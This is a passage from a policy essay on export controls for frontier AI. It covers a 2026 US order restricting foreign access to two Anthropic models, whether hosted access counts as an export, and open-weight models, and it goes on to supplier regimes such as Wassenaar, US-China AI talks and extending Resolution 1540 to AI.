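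The order fully demonstrated the government's power, since no foreigner could use either model through Anthropic, but it did much less to deny the capability that had worried the government. Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models had the same capability, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese open-weight developer Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the order did not cover those models, so anyone seeking that capability could have switched within minutes.

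This does not settle the question for Mythos 5, which Anthropic rates as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. The controls on Mythos 5 did withhold a scarce capability, but they also withheld it from defenders. According to Cody, Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities before the shutdown. Supporters of delay want governments to use the time gained to repair such flaws, but the order interrupted that work for two weeks.

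### Whether hosted access is an export

If a foreigner's use of a hosted model counts as an export, the US government can require a license for access to any American model it considers sensitive. Otherwise, much of the June order had no legal basis.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things the government might have been controlling: the model's weights, particular answers, and access itself. Weights are the easiest to fit into export law, since they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would not affect ordinary users, who never receive them. It would mainly affect a developer's foreign employees, including some of the people best able to fix a dangerous model. Particular answers could count as controlled technology if they contain the information necessary to make or use a listed item. A control on access is the hardest to justify,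 and Rozenshtein thinks the department would have to argue that the safeguards were too weak to block dangerous answers.

In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, BIS, took the position that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, and the law firm Mayer Brown notes that cloud companies widely rely on them.

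*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay from the Harvard Law Review, examines the "deemed export" rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States. BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, and that potential access is not enough. A Fable user never sees the weights, the architecture or the code.

The government's best reply is that distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers, can transfer part of the model's ability without transferring its weights. The essay answers with an analogy to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, but the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. The analogy works for foreigners inside the United States but is less helpful for users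 abroad, because sending object code to another country is an ordinary export. A simpler argument for users abroad is that the provider sends them no copy of the program at all.

The essay also mentions an exemption for widely disseminated software, which could protect Anthropic. This argument is awkward to combine with the others, because if customers never received the model, Anthropic can hardly have disseminated it to them. The government would have the reverse problem, because arguing that customers did receive the model would help Anthropic claim the exemption.

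Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority over remote access to controlled items. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS regulate such access and penalise violations, as it already does for exports. Two senators, one from each party, had introduced a companion bill in December 2025. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that its definition of cloud infrastructure is too narrow. The legislation was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

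Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS currently lacks the power. That reading is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency arguably already has. The sponsors themselves claim only that the 2018 act does not "explicitly" address remote access (Sen. McCormick's office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The bill would not be enough on its own, because BIS would still have to decide which models count as controlled items.

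According to Morrison Foerster, a BIS rule of November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The rule controls the chip, which is plainly an item under export law, so BIS did not have to call renting out computing power an export. BIS (2026) presents the rule as covering remote access to chips and servers, but the rule does not obviously apply to someone who only asks a hosted model questions.

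Legion LegalTech, an American company whose Canadian developers lost access to Fable 5, challenged the order in court. It argued that the order exceeded the department's authority and that no existing control classification covers cloud-hosted models, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. One of its lawyers complained in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge has ruled on whether it can, so the department could send a similar letter at any time.

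### Open-weight models

The June order took effect because one company controlled the servers. It would not have worked on an open-weight model. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, it could have stopped offering the model on 12 June, but everyone who had downloaded it would have kept a working copy. Anyone with enough computing power can use such a model "however they like" (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Users can also retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot see what they ask it.

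When one company publishes its model weights, governments also gain less from controlling another company's models. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. Requiring a licence for a closed model therefore denies others its general level of ability for about that long. The delay can be shorter for a particular skill. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was far better at hacking than its predecessor, even though Moonshot had filtered the model's training data.

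Training is becoming more efficient, which helps to explain why the gap between the leading developer and its followers stays small. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a developer six months behind needs only 1/√6, or about 40 per cent, of the compute that the leader used. Controls on chips can lengthen the gap, but they have to outweigh this continuing fall in the compute required.

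*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control when they publish weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Controls are most useful before publication, when a government can still require tests or ask a developer to withhold a model. This is also the only stage at which they can prevent the file itself from spreading.

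Once a model has been published, officials have to control other things its users need. A very large model still requires expensive hardware, bought or rented. Most users of such models reach them through a hosting company, which can check customers and refuse service much as the original developer could. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls that miss their aims, also says that the companies providing access are often the best placed to act. Someone making a pathogen needs laboratory supplies as well as advice. A government can also try to slow the next open-weight model by restricting the distillation of closed ones.

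These measures work poorly against a small group that owns a few suitable machines and avoids attention. They work better against large operations, such as an automated hacking campaign that runs thousands of copies at once, because such operations need a lot of rented hardware.

Governments have so far done little about published weights. The American AI Diffusion Rule exempted them, and China's draft list excludes models that are already public. Webster notes that Xi Jinping endorsed open source in July 2026 while also calling for AI to be secure and controllable, and thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. In Washington, the treasury secretary said that sanctions over Chinese models were "on the table", and more than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions, according to an article in Lawfare. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight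 Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List, its main export blacklist, over distillation. A listing would hurt the developer's business but would not remove copies of its models that people had already downloaded.

### Whether a licence to publish weights would restrict free speech

In the United States, requiring a licence to publish model weights could also be unconstitutional. The First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to require permission before someone speaks (a "prior restraint"). However, Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

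The Bernstein panel protected source code because programmers read it to understand one another's ideas. In 2000, a federal appeals court in Ohio also held, in an encryption case, that the First Amendment protects source code. Weights have a weaker claim to protection because they are billions of numbers produced by a training process, and nobody can learn much by reading them. In this respect they resemble object code, which people run and rarely read. But researchers do publish weights so that others can study how models work, and a model's main product is text. A court could easily protect a scientist who shares a small model for study and still let the government regulate a company that releases a very capable one.

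The courts have repeatedly avoided deciding how far export licensing can restrict publication, and officials can keep a doubtful power for years by giving way whenever a challenge becomes serious. In Bernstein's case, the government changed its rules before the courts settled the question. The Second Circuit (2020) dismissed Christopher Stagg's challenge to the licensing of military technical data after concluding that his plans needed no licence. In a long dispute over files for 3-D-printed guns, the government argued that the constitutional claims were moot because the agency no longer regulated exports of the files, according to *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), a ruling from a federal court in Texas. Legion's case over Fable 5 then ended in much the same way.

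Vagle advises building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whatever the courts eventually decide. The Supreme Court set out the usual protections in 1965, in a case about film censorship. The licensing office must decide within a short, fixed time, the applicant must be able to get a prompt court ruling, and the government must justify a refusal. A licence for weights could meet these conditions. The June order would have fallen far short of them, since it took effect immediately, set no deadline, and left the secretary free to change the terms. Such safeguards would help even a company that does not care about free speech, because it would know how long it might have to wait.

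### Where restricted users go

Critics also argue that restrictions send users to systems that governments understand less well. A Just Security article on American and Chinese technology predicts that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would shift the rest of the world towards Chinese models, because most universities, start-ups and governments cannot afford to build their own. An earlier Just Security article, on blanket export bans, argues that controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check every customer, and would do little about risks from abroad.

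The prediction is plausible for American rules that apply only to American developers. It is a weaker argument against imposing any duty at all, because a government can require the same tests of every open-weight model companies offer in its market, wherever the developer is based. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, published by Tech Policy Press, calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that their developers should still reduce foreseeable risks.

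Chinese open-weight models are also not obviously less transparent. Anyone can download and test them, which is impossible with a closed American model. But governments lose the ability to see how people use them. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's coding tool against about 30 companies and public bodies. Cody cites this as proof that controls cannot separate attackers from defenders, since the group had pretended to be a security company doing authorised tests. That is a fair criticism of filters that check one request at a time, but Anthropic discovered the campaign because it could see the activity on its own servers. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider would have had records to examine.

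Restricting hosted access too tightly may therefore deprive a government of its best source of information about misuse. Nobody has published figures on how many Fable 5 users moved to other models during the 18 days in June, or where they went, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Published weights, closed weights and hosted access

Critics are right that governments cannot deny access to published model weights, because they cannot take back a file that thousands of people hold. A licence requirement that begins after publication mostly burdens law-abiding companies. Controls on hardware, hosting companies and laboratory supplies can still make harmful use slower and more expensive, but that is a different aim from denying access to the model.

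Closed weights can be denied, at least for some months and possibly longer for a specialised model that nobody else is trying to reproduce, because an outsider must either steal the file or pay for the training. Export licences play only a small part in this, since developers already have commercial reasons not to send weights abroad. Theft is the more serious danger, and security standards would do more than a licence to prevent it. Whether the delay justifies the restrictions depends on whether someone uses it, as the Glasswing partners did when they searched for flaws before attackers had similar tools.

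Hosted access is the easiest kind to deny, because the provider can end it in an afternoon, and the easiest to restore. It is also the only kind for which a control can distinguish between users once the model is in service. The June order wasted that advantage by excluding people by nationality, which Anthropic could not check and which is a poor guide to a person's intentions. A narrower rule would have the provider vet customers only for access to the few abilities that matter. Rejected customers could still turn to open-weight models, so the rule would protect only abilities those models do not yet have, and a government would have to remove each ability from the list once they gained it.

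## Whether rival states would accept common rules

The best open-weight models come from China, so how long an American restriction on a closed model remains useful depends partly on what Chinese developers publish. Export controls have always had this problem, because when one major supplier ignores a control, much of the trade moves to that supplier.

Rival states already apply different rules to exports of nuclear reactors. The United States and Japan expect their customers to accept the IAEA's stricter inspections, based on the model protocol of 1997. A government that dislikes those inspections can buy from Russia, China or South Korea, which do not insist on them. Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state responsible for non-proliferation, writes in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World* (2022) that irresponsibility has become "a de facto marketing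 tool".

Suppose American law made developers check the identity of anyone who wants advanced help with virology, and a Chinese company then published a comparable model with no checks. People with something to hide would switch to it, and so would honest biologists who found the checks tedious. The American developer would lose customers without making anyone much safer, and would soon ask Congress to drop the rule.

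### The deadlock in the Wassenaar Arrangement

Wassenaar replaced COCOM, which the United States and its allies set up in 1949 to keep technology from the Soviet bloc. COCOM's members needed unanimous approval to export the most sensitive items. They dissolved it in 1994. Wassenaar, founded in 1996, names no target country and lets each member make its own licensing decisions. Russia joined, but China did not. Ford attributes China's exclusion to its human rights record and its sales to pariah states, since few people then saw it as a serious rival.

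This membership is poorly suited to AI. Russia can block new entries to the lists even though it has no leading AI developer, and China, which has several, has not committed to following the lists.

Russia has obstructed more proposals since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* describes progress on new dual-use listings as "effectively stalled" by Russia's veto. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can still update older entries. At their latest reported plenary, on 3–4 December 2025, they updated controls on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions no new entry for AI or advanced chips. The next plenary is due in Vienna in December 2026.

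Members keep their proceedings confidential, so outsiders cannot be sure which members blocked which proposals. CSIS says it is unclear why Russia did not block a control on chip-design software in 2021. The timing probably explains this, because members agreed to the control before the invasion of Ukraine and the Western export restrictions that followed. Mariani adds in *Export Controls Beyond Security* that Russia reportedly uses the group's information-sharing to gather intelligence. Other members therefore have a reason not to say in meetings which AI abilities worry them most.

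Expelling Russia would not make the group act quickly. The Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons, is the only supplier group without Russia, and its members think fairly alike. It has agreed on changes to its control list more consistently than the other groups. But it also works by consensus and meets only once or twice a year, and Brockmann (2025) finds in *The Australia Group at 40* that it has had no major reform in ten years. States also hesitate to list a technology whose technical characteristics are still changing, as AI's are.

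Governments then need more time to write a Wassenaar decision into law. The European Commission added the 2025 decisions to its control list in September 2026, nine months after the plenary. The British version was due to take effect on 1 December, almost a year after the plenary, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), a repost of the official notice. Open-weight models follow closed ones within months, so a model with an ability that Wassenaar listed this December could be available to download before the control reached British law.

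### Ways round the consensus rule

Some governments already add the same entries to their national lists without waiting for Wassenaar. The EU and the United Kingdom adopted matching controls in late 2025, and Mondaq's *European Commission revises dual use list* notes that the United States had already introduced many of them. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the EU's latest update adds some advanced computing chips and equipment for inspecting the masks used in chipmaking. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) lists similar categories for Britain but does not mention AI models.

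Alan Estevez, who ran American export controls under President Biden, also wanted a new group, a "fifth mechanism" that might not need consensus. It would have to exist alongside Wassenaar, because many countries base their export laws on Wassenaar's lists, and CSIS warns that leaving would be immensely complex for them.

Ford prefers small "sub-regimes" of like-minded states that dominate one technology. For chips, Ford suggests the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Part of this group already exists informally. The United States secured parallel commitments from Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan in January 2023, three months after restricting chip sales to China.

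Ford would also base controls more on the destination than on the item. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to let the armed forces use any civilian technology, so a promise that a Chinese buyer is civilian means little. Members would trade freely with friendly countries, refuse almost everything to Russia and China, and treat the rest according to how far they cooperate.

| Arrangement | Gain in speed | Loss in coverage |
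|---|---|---|
| Matching national lists | Each government can act as soon as its own law allows | Only states that choose to copy the entry; wording may differ between them |
| New general group without Russia | No Russian veto, and possibly majority decisions; but founding it could take years | Russia, China and probably states that avoid taking sides |
| Small group for one technology | A handful of governments can agree within months | Every other supplier, including new ones |

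The loss of coverage matters much less for chips than for AI models. The six governments on Ford's list can control most of the chip supply for now, but Ford warns that even COCOM's success may be hard to repeat because China can now develop so much technology itself. No group without China can control the supply of models.

For models that could help someone design a pathogen, the Australia Group looks like a better starting point than Wassenaar. Its guidelines already cover intangible transfers and non-State actors, it has a permanent meeting of experts on new technologies, and Russia cannot block its decisions. Its members can also adopt a change between meetings if no member objects by a deadline. But China belongs to neither group.

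### American and Chinese interests

The United States and China have both moved to restrict frontier AI this year, Washington with its June order on two Anthropic models and Beijing with a draft list of restricted technologies. They acted separately and partly against each other. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that each sees the other as the problem.

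China also uses the language of non-proliferation to justify retaliation. In July 2026 it banned exports of dual-use items to 14 European entities, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall. Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026) cites "international non-proliferation obligations" as a reason, but quotes a spokesperson who called the ban a response to EU sanctions on 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong. Other countries will find it harder to recognise a real proliferation concern if governments use the same words in trade disputes.

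The two governments have nevertheless started talking:

- **May 2026:** At a summit in Beijing, they agreed to hold new talks on AI safety. Former American officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.
- **20 September:** Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. The two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report.
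- **25–26 September:** After a summit in Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for reporting incidents.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit produced no formal agreement on AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time. The announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not mention terrorists or other non-State actors. A channel for incidents helps two governments avoid misunderstanding an accident or an attack, but it does not oblige either to keep a dangerous model from anyone. It could still lead to a broader agreement. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, five years before they signed the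 NPT.

### The case against an agreement with China

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (July 2026), Dodge and Hochberg argued that China would sign an AI agreement in order to break it. American courts and regulators would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore the rules. China is also behind in the most advanced models and chips, so it would gain from anything that slowed the leader.

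Dodge and Hochberg think inspectors could not catch cheating, because the same model can serve harmless and hostile purposes. They want the United States to press its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access, software and expertise for as long as the West controls these inputs, which they estimate will be five to ten years.

This is a strong argument against a treaty that limits each country's own AI. Ford's account of missile controls supports it, describing how China repeatedly promised to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime's standards, won relief from American sanctions at least twice by making such promises, and broke them.

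The argument is much weaker against an agreement about non-State actors, which Dodge and Hochberg hardly discuss. Such an agreement would not require China or the United States to limit its own models. China would gain little by cheating, because a pathogen made by terrorists could spread to Chinese cities as easily as American ones. Denying China chips would not stop a terrorist from downloading a Chinese model that already exists.

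Rivals can restrict each other's technology while cooperating on non-proliferation. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the NPT together while COCOM was denying the Soviet Union advanced Western equipment. Ford thinks the great powers still share an interest in keeping weapons of mass destruction from others, and therefore considers the groups set up to control these weapons sound, despite their stalemates. But Ford considers the conventional arms regimes, including Wassenaar, unsuited to an age of rivalry.

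AI spans that division. Pathogen design belongs with weapons of mass destruction, where the interests of Washington and Beijing largely coincide. Chips and general-purpose models affect economic and conventional military power, where those interests mostly conflict. Hacking lies between the two, because states hack too, sometimes through groups they deny having links to. A rule against supplying "non-State" hackers would therefore lead to disputes over which hackers work for which state.

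Even a shared fear of pathogens may not be enough to make rival states accept common rules. The nuclear powers wanted few countries to have the bomb, since every new owner reduced their advantage. AI developers, however, want as many users as possible, and Beijing is courting other countries with open models. China would lose influence and customers under a rule that restricted the publication of model weights, whereas the Soviet Union gave up very little under the NPT.

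The easiest measures to agree on are therefore those that don't restrict most releases. China and the United States could both test models for help with listed pathogens before publication, warn each other when someone steals the weights of a dangerous model, and prosecute people who supply one to terrorists. Each could do this under its own law, without letting in the other's inspectors. The difficulty would come when a Chinese or American company wanted to publish a model that had failed the test.

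### States without advanced chips or frontier models

Most countries would have to accept rules that others had written. Brockmann records that developing states have renewed their criticism of all four supplier groups, and that the UN General Assembly has adopted three resolutions, all proposed by China, on the "peaceful uses" of technology. The first, in 2021, expressed concern about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries. These complaints concern export controls in general and predate the disputes over AI models, but they apply quite easily to AI. The American AI Diffusion Rule would have capped chip imports for about 120 countries, by Mariani's count, whether or not they had done anything wrong.

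States outside a control group also object to being excluded from its decisions. The Australia Group's members promise not to impede trade unless it could contribute to chemical or biological weapons, but they alone judge which trade could. The group does publish the factors it considers before listing an item, so outsiders can anticipate a new control and object to it. Any group that listed AI models could easily do the same.

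China presents itself as the champion of these states. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, whose aims include sharing technology. Dodge and Hochberg see this as an attempt to write the rules and spread Western technology to China and its allies. Even if they are right about the motive, a government with no frontier developer may prefer an offer of technology to a list of technology it cannot buy. But China's position is becoming awkward, because its own draft list would require foreign customers to wait for Chinese licences.

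These countries have reasons to want some controls. Many have weak hospitals and poorly defended computer systems, and would suffer badly from an engineered disease or an automated cyberattack. But they depend on open-weight models more than rich countries do, so they would probably accept a narrow rule on pathogen design far more readily than a general limit on publishing models.

### The Manchester Compact

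Britain is trying to agree principles first. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" that he hopes to conclude during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
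3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays "out of the hands of bad actors".

Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and will offer its expertise to other countries. That offer could appeal to governments that cannot test frontier models themselves. But the institute warns that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

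*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Britain as presenting itself as an "honest broker". The G20 is a sensible place to try, because it includes the United States, China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. But it also includes Russia and works by consensus, so the Compact could meet the same obstacle as Wassenaar. Russia may object less to a statement of principles, because that would not stop it from buying anything.

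Principles have sometimes led to binding rules between rivals. The UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on outer space in 1963, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty based on it in 1967. The record on AI is less encouraging. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a British summit in 2023, but they have not made a binding agreement since. Two summits later, in Paris in 2025, neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement.

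The fourth guardrail comes closest to non-proliferation and is the vaguest. The United States could take "bad actors" to include Chinese companies, and China certainly would not. Britain could instead use the definition of a non-State actor in Resolution 1540, which the United States, China and Russia all voted for in 2004. It could also name the first abilities that such actors should not get, starting with help in making pathogens. If the G20 cannot agree on even this, its members are far from accepting binding rules.

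Waiting to see whether rival states will accept common rules delays regulation at home. Britain is putting international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). British ministers could introduce duties on testing and incident reporting now and adjust them later, which would also give other governments a working example to copy.

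## Whether extension would weaken existing prevention

If rival states agreed on common rules for AI, governments would have to decide whether to add those rules to the existing regimes. Some diplomats and researchers fear that doing so would damage the controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

Supporters and opponents of extension both appeal to prevention. Nicolini argues that gaps around AI "undermine the preventive logic" of Resolution 1540, because armed groups can get AI tools more easily than nerve agents. Objectors answer that prevention works only if officials know what to stop and have time to stop it, and that adding AI would make both harder. Different objectors make different arguments for this, and each argument needs its own answer.

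### More work for the same officials

Nicolini herself accepts that amending Resolution 1540 could stretch it too far. India made a broader version of this point in April 2004, during the Security Council's open debate on the draft resolution. Its representative warned against applying "traditionally understood categories of arms control" in new areas where definitions are unsettled (UN Security Council, *4950th meeting*, verbatim record, 2004). States would interpret the terms differently, and their unequal ability to carry out the duties would add to the problem.

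South Africa wanted the resolution to include detailed lists so that officials would "know exactly what to control". It pointed out that rules on dual-use materials could affect hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics. The Council left the lists to each state. A government can copy the Nuclear Suppliers Group's entry for centrifuge parts, but no agreed entry exists for AI models. One country might therefore set its threshold by training compute while another tests models for knowledge of pathogens.

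Many governments already struggle to meet their non-proliferation duties. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) reports that 185 of the UN's 193 members have filed the first report that Resolution 1540 requires, but only 124 have added further information and 38 have submitted an action plan. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, 60 of 189 parties have filed the voluntary annual report every year since 2020, and 35 had never filed one by mid-2025. Studies cited in the paper attribute these gaps mainly to too few staff and too little continuity, and less to political resistance.

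Licensing AI models would also leave officers less time for other applications. Suppose an office has 20 licensing officers who each work 200 days a year, and it receives 2,000 applications. Each application gets an average of two days. If AI models bring in another 6,000 applications and the office hires nobody, the average for all applications, including those for pathogens and nuclear equipment, falls to half a day.

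The concern about staffing is the best-supported part of the objection, because the shortage already exists. But a government could solve much of the problem by hiring more people, so the shortage is as much a reason to fund an extension properly as to avoid one.

### Kim's argument about the end user

Licensing officers weigh at least four things: the item, its destination, its stated end use and the end user. AI makes the first three less informative, as Hyuk Kim argues in *Artificial Intelligence*. The argument goes as follows:

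1. The item reveals little, because AI is a set of techniques that every industry can use. An engineer who knows how to detect anomalies in data could write software to find faults in an ordinary factory, or in equipment that makes controlled materials.
2. The stated end use is unreliable, because the recipient can retrain the model. Kim cites an experiment in which E. S. Kim and colleagues (2023) took a surveillance model trained on daytime colour images and taught it to detect people at night. They used only infrared images and needed none of the original training data.
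3. The destination matters less, because a developer can send software by email, and a weapons programme can rent AI chips abroad without importing any. Scientists of different nationalities can also share the knowledge without leaving the country.
4. Officials therefore have to rely mainly on who the end user is.

States agree that prominent terrorist organisations should not get dangerous technology, but they agree on few other users who should be denied it. If the foreign ministry has more influence over licensing than the non-proliferation experts, it may refuse a foreign laboratory because of its country's politics. The laboratory's government will then assume that the exporting state regards it as a rival. Kim expects that this would, over time, shift the focus of Resolution 1540 from non-State actors to states.

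Kim connects this to fears several governments expressed in 2004. Pakistan's representative told the UN Security Council that the draft resolution allowed for further decisions, which could enlarge its scope "beyond non-State actors". He also objected that duties imposed on states could affect their national security and right of self-defence. Pakistan nevertheless voted for the resolution six days later. Its representative said it shared the aim of keeping these weapons from terrorists, although some provisions of an earlier draft had raised concerns "of a systemic nature".

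Kim's first three steps describe general-purpose models well but are less convincing for a model trained only on viral genomes, since an official can learn a good deal about its possible uses from the model itself.

The shift in focus to end users also predates AI. South Africa pointed out in 2004 that terrorists were unlikely to apply for a licence in their own name and would use front companies. Stopping them would therefore depend less on listing the item than on intelligence about its real end use. Officials who license physical goods such as pumps face the same problem. Resolution 1540 calls for end-user controls, and its duty to control related materials applies regardless of who holds them, so the resolution has never concerned only non-State actors.

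Kim's argument about the politics is stronger. The United States and China both see AI as the key to future power, while few governments see pumps that way. A refusal to export an AI model is therefore more likely to reflect rivalry than a refusal to export a pump, and other governments are more likely to suspect rivalry even when the exporter has good evidence against the buyer.

### Drones and the presumption of denial

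Another worry is that extension could weaken the strictest existing controls. Under current regimes, officials refuse export licences for a few especially dangerous items unless there is an exceptional reason. If general-purpose AI models were added to this category, they would have to approve nearly all applications, because most applicants would want the models for ordinary work. Officials might then get used to making exceptions for the other items too.

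The Missile Technology Control Regime offers a partial test of whether extending a regime weakens it. The G7 countries founded it in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. Members are supposed to apply a "presumption of denial" to exports of large missiles and drones, which the regime classes as Category I, and may never export the factories that make them.

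In 1987 a large drone was in effect a slow cruise missile. Armed forces later began to use drones more like aircraft, to watch an area for hours and return to base. The American MQ-9 Reaper easily meets the Category I thresholds, so the United States refused to sell it to many countries. China, which is not a member, sold armed drones to several of them, including Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Civilian use also spread, although most commercial drones are far too small for Category I.

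The United States tried to persuade the other members to loosen the rule, failed to get consensus, and then changed its own interpretation. The United States Studies Centre's *US MTCR reform and its implications for Australian industry and defence* (2025) lists the main steps:

| Date | American change |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | Drones with a top speed below 800 km/h no longer face a presumption of denial |
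| March 2023 | Exports of satellites and their components to members of the regime no longer face it |
| January 2025 | Officials get more "flexibility" to approve Category I exports, including missiles and space launchers, to certain partners |
| January 2025 | The ban on exporting factories apparently applies only to complete ones that can make a Category I system independently |
| April 2025 | President Trump orders a further review of the regime's restrictions |

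The 2020 change was narrow. Its speed limit fell between the Reaper drone, which flies at under 500 kilometres an hour, and the Tomahawk cruise missile, which flies at nearly 900. But less than five years later, the government had loosened the rule for missiles as well. In May 2025 two members of Congress proposed removing the presumption of denial for exports to NATO members and other close allies. This sequence roughly matches the dilution argument's prediction.

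It is harder to show that drones caused the reforms. The United States Studies Centre attributes them to a wish to arm allies, share production with them and compete with Chinese, Russian and Israeli firms. Washington might have wanted to sell missiles to Australia and Japan even if drones like the Reaper had never existed. It had also made exceptions long before 2020, such as selling Tomahawks to Britain in the 1990s.

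It is also not clear that prevention suffered. The recent Tomahawk approvals were for Japan, Australia and the Netherlands, none of which is trying to build weapons of mass destruction. The missile regime would have failed more seriously if members had started selling to countries they previously considered dangerous, or if buyers had passed the technology on. The United States Studies Centre gives no figures on either, and recommends that American officials start collecting data on diversion and on the effects of the reforms.

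The United States Studies Centre cites a 2024 analysis by Greenwalt and Corben that found resistance to the reforms in the State Department, the White House and parts of Congress. One reason was a wish to preserve one of the few remaining arms control arrangements that include both the United States and Russia.

The precedent is also imperfect because the missile regime covered drones from the start. It shows what can happen when a strictly controlled item becomes commonplace, but AI is commonplace already. Governments could avoid repeating the mistake by not applying a presumption of denial to general-purpose models from the outset. Most AI models would belong in something like the missile regime's second category, which covers less sensitive items that officials judge case by case.

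### Lost goodwill and reopened texts

Refusing AI to poorer countries would strain the peaceful-uses bargain, in which states give up weapons in return for access to peaceful technology, because a model they are refused might also help hospitals, schools and vaccine laboratories.

India complained in 2004 that export controls often denied technology to "responsible nations which play the game by the rules". China wanted the UN Security Council to guarantee every country's right to share in dual-use advances for peaceful purposes. Iran also objected to the procedure, and its representative denied in *Statement by Mr. Danesh-Yazdi on the Draft Resolution on Nonproliferation* that the UN Charter allowed the Council "to act as a global legislature".

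Goodwill matters because Resolution 1540 depends on work that only national governments can do. A resentful government can avoid that work without openly defying the Security Council, by passing a law and filing a report but giving its customs service no money to enforce the law.

There is little sign that resentment has had this effect so far, since lack of capacity seems to explain most of the missing reports. But controls on widely used AI models would cause far more resentment than the existing lists do, because nearly all governments want AI, while few need a machine for spraying nerve agent.

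The risk in changing an agreed text is different, because every party can ask for something in return. In 2004 many states wanted Resolution 1540 to say more about disarmament. Britain's representative told the Security Council that adding too many issues would "risk deadlock". Spain feared that too many paragraphs on disarmament would dilute the resolution's purpose, according to the United Nations' *Speakers in Security Council Debate on Weapons of Mass Destruction Express Doubts* (2004).

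Adding AI could prompt similar bargaining, for example over the footnote that ties "related materials" to control lists. In 2004, Pakistan objected that states outside the supplier groups should not have to accept those groups' lists. If the Council reopened the footnote to mention AI, a member could revive that objection and ask for a narrower definition.

A failed negotiation would leave the existing duties in force, though, and any permanent member could veto an attempt to weaken them. The danger is greater in 2032, when the 1540 committee will need a new mandate and a permanent member could make its agreement depend on what the decision included about AI.

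### What the existing rules already cover

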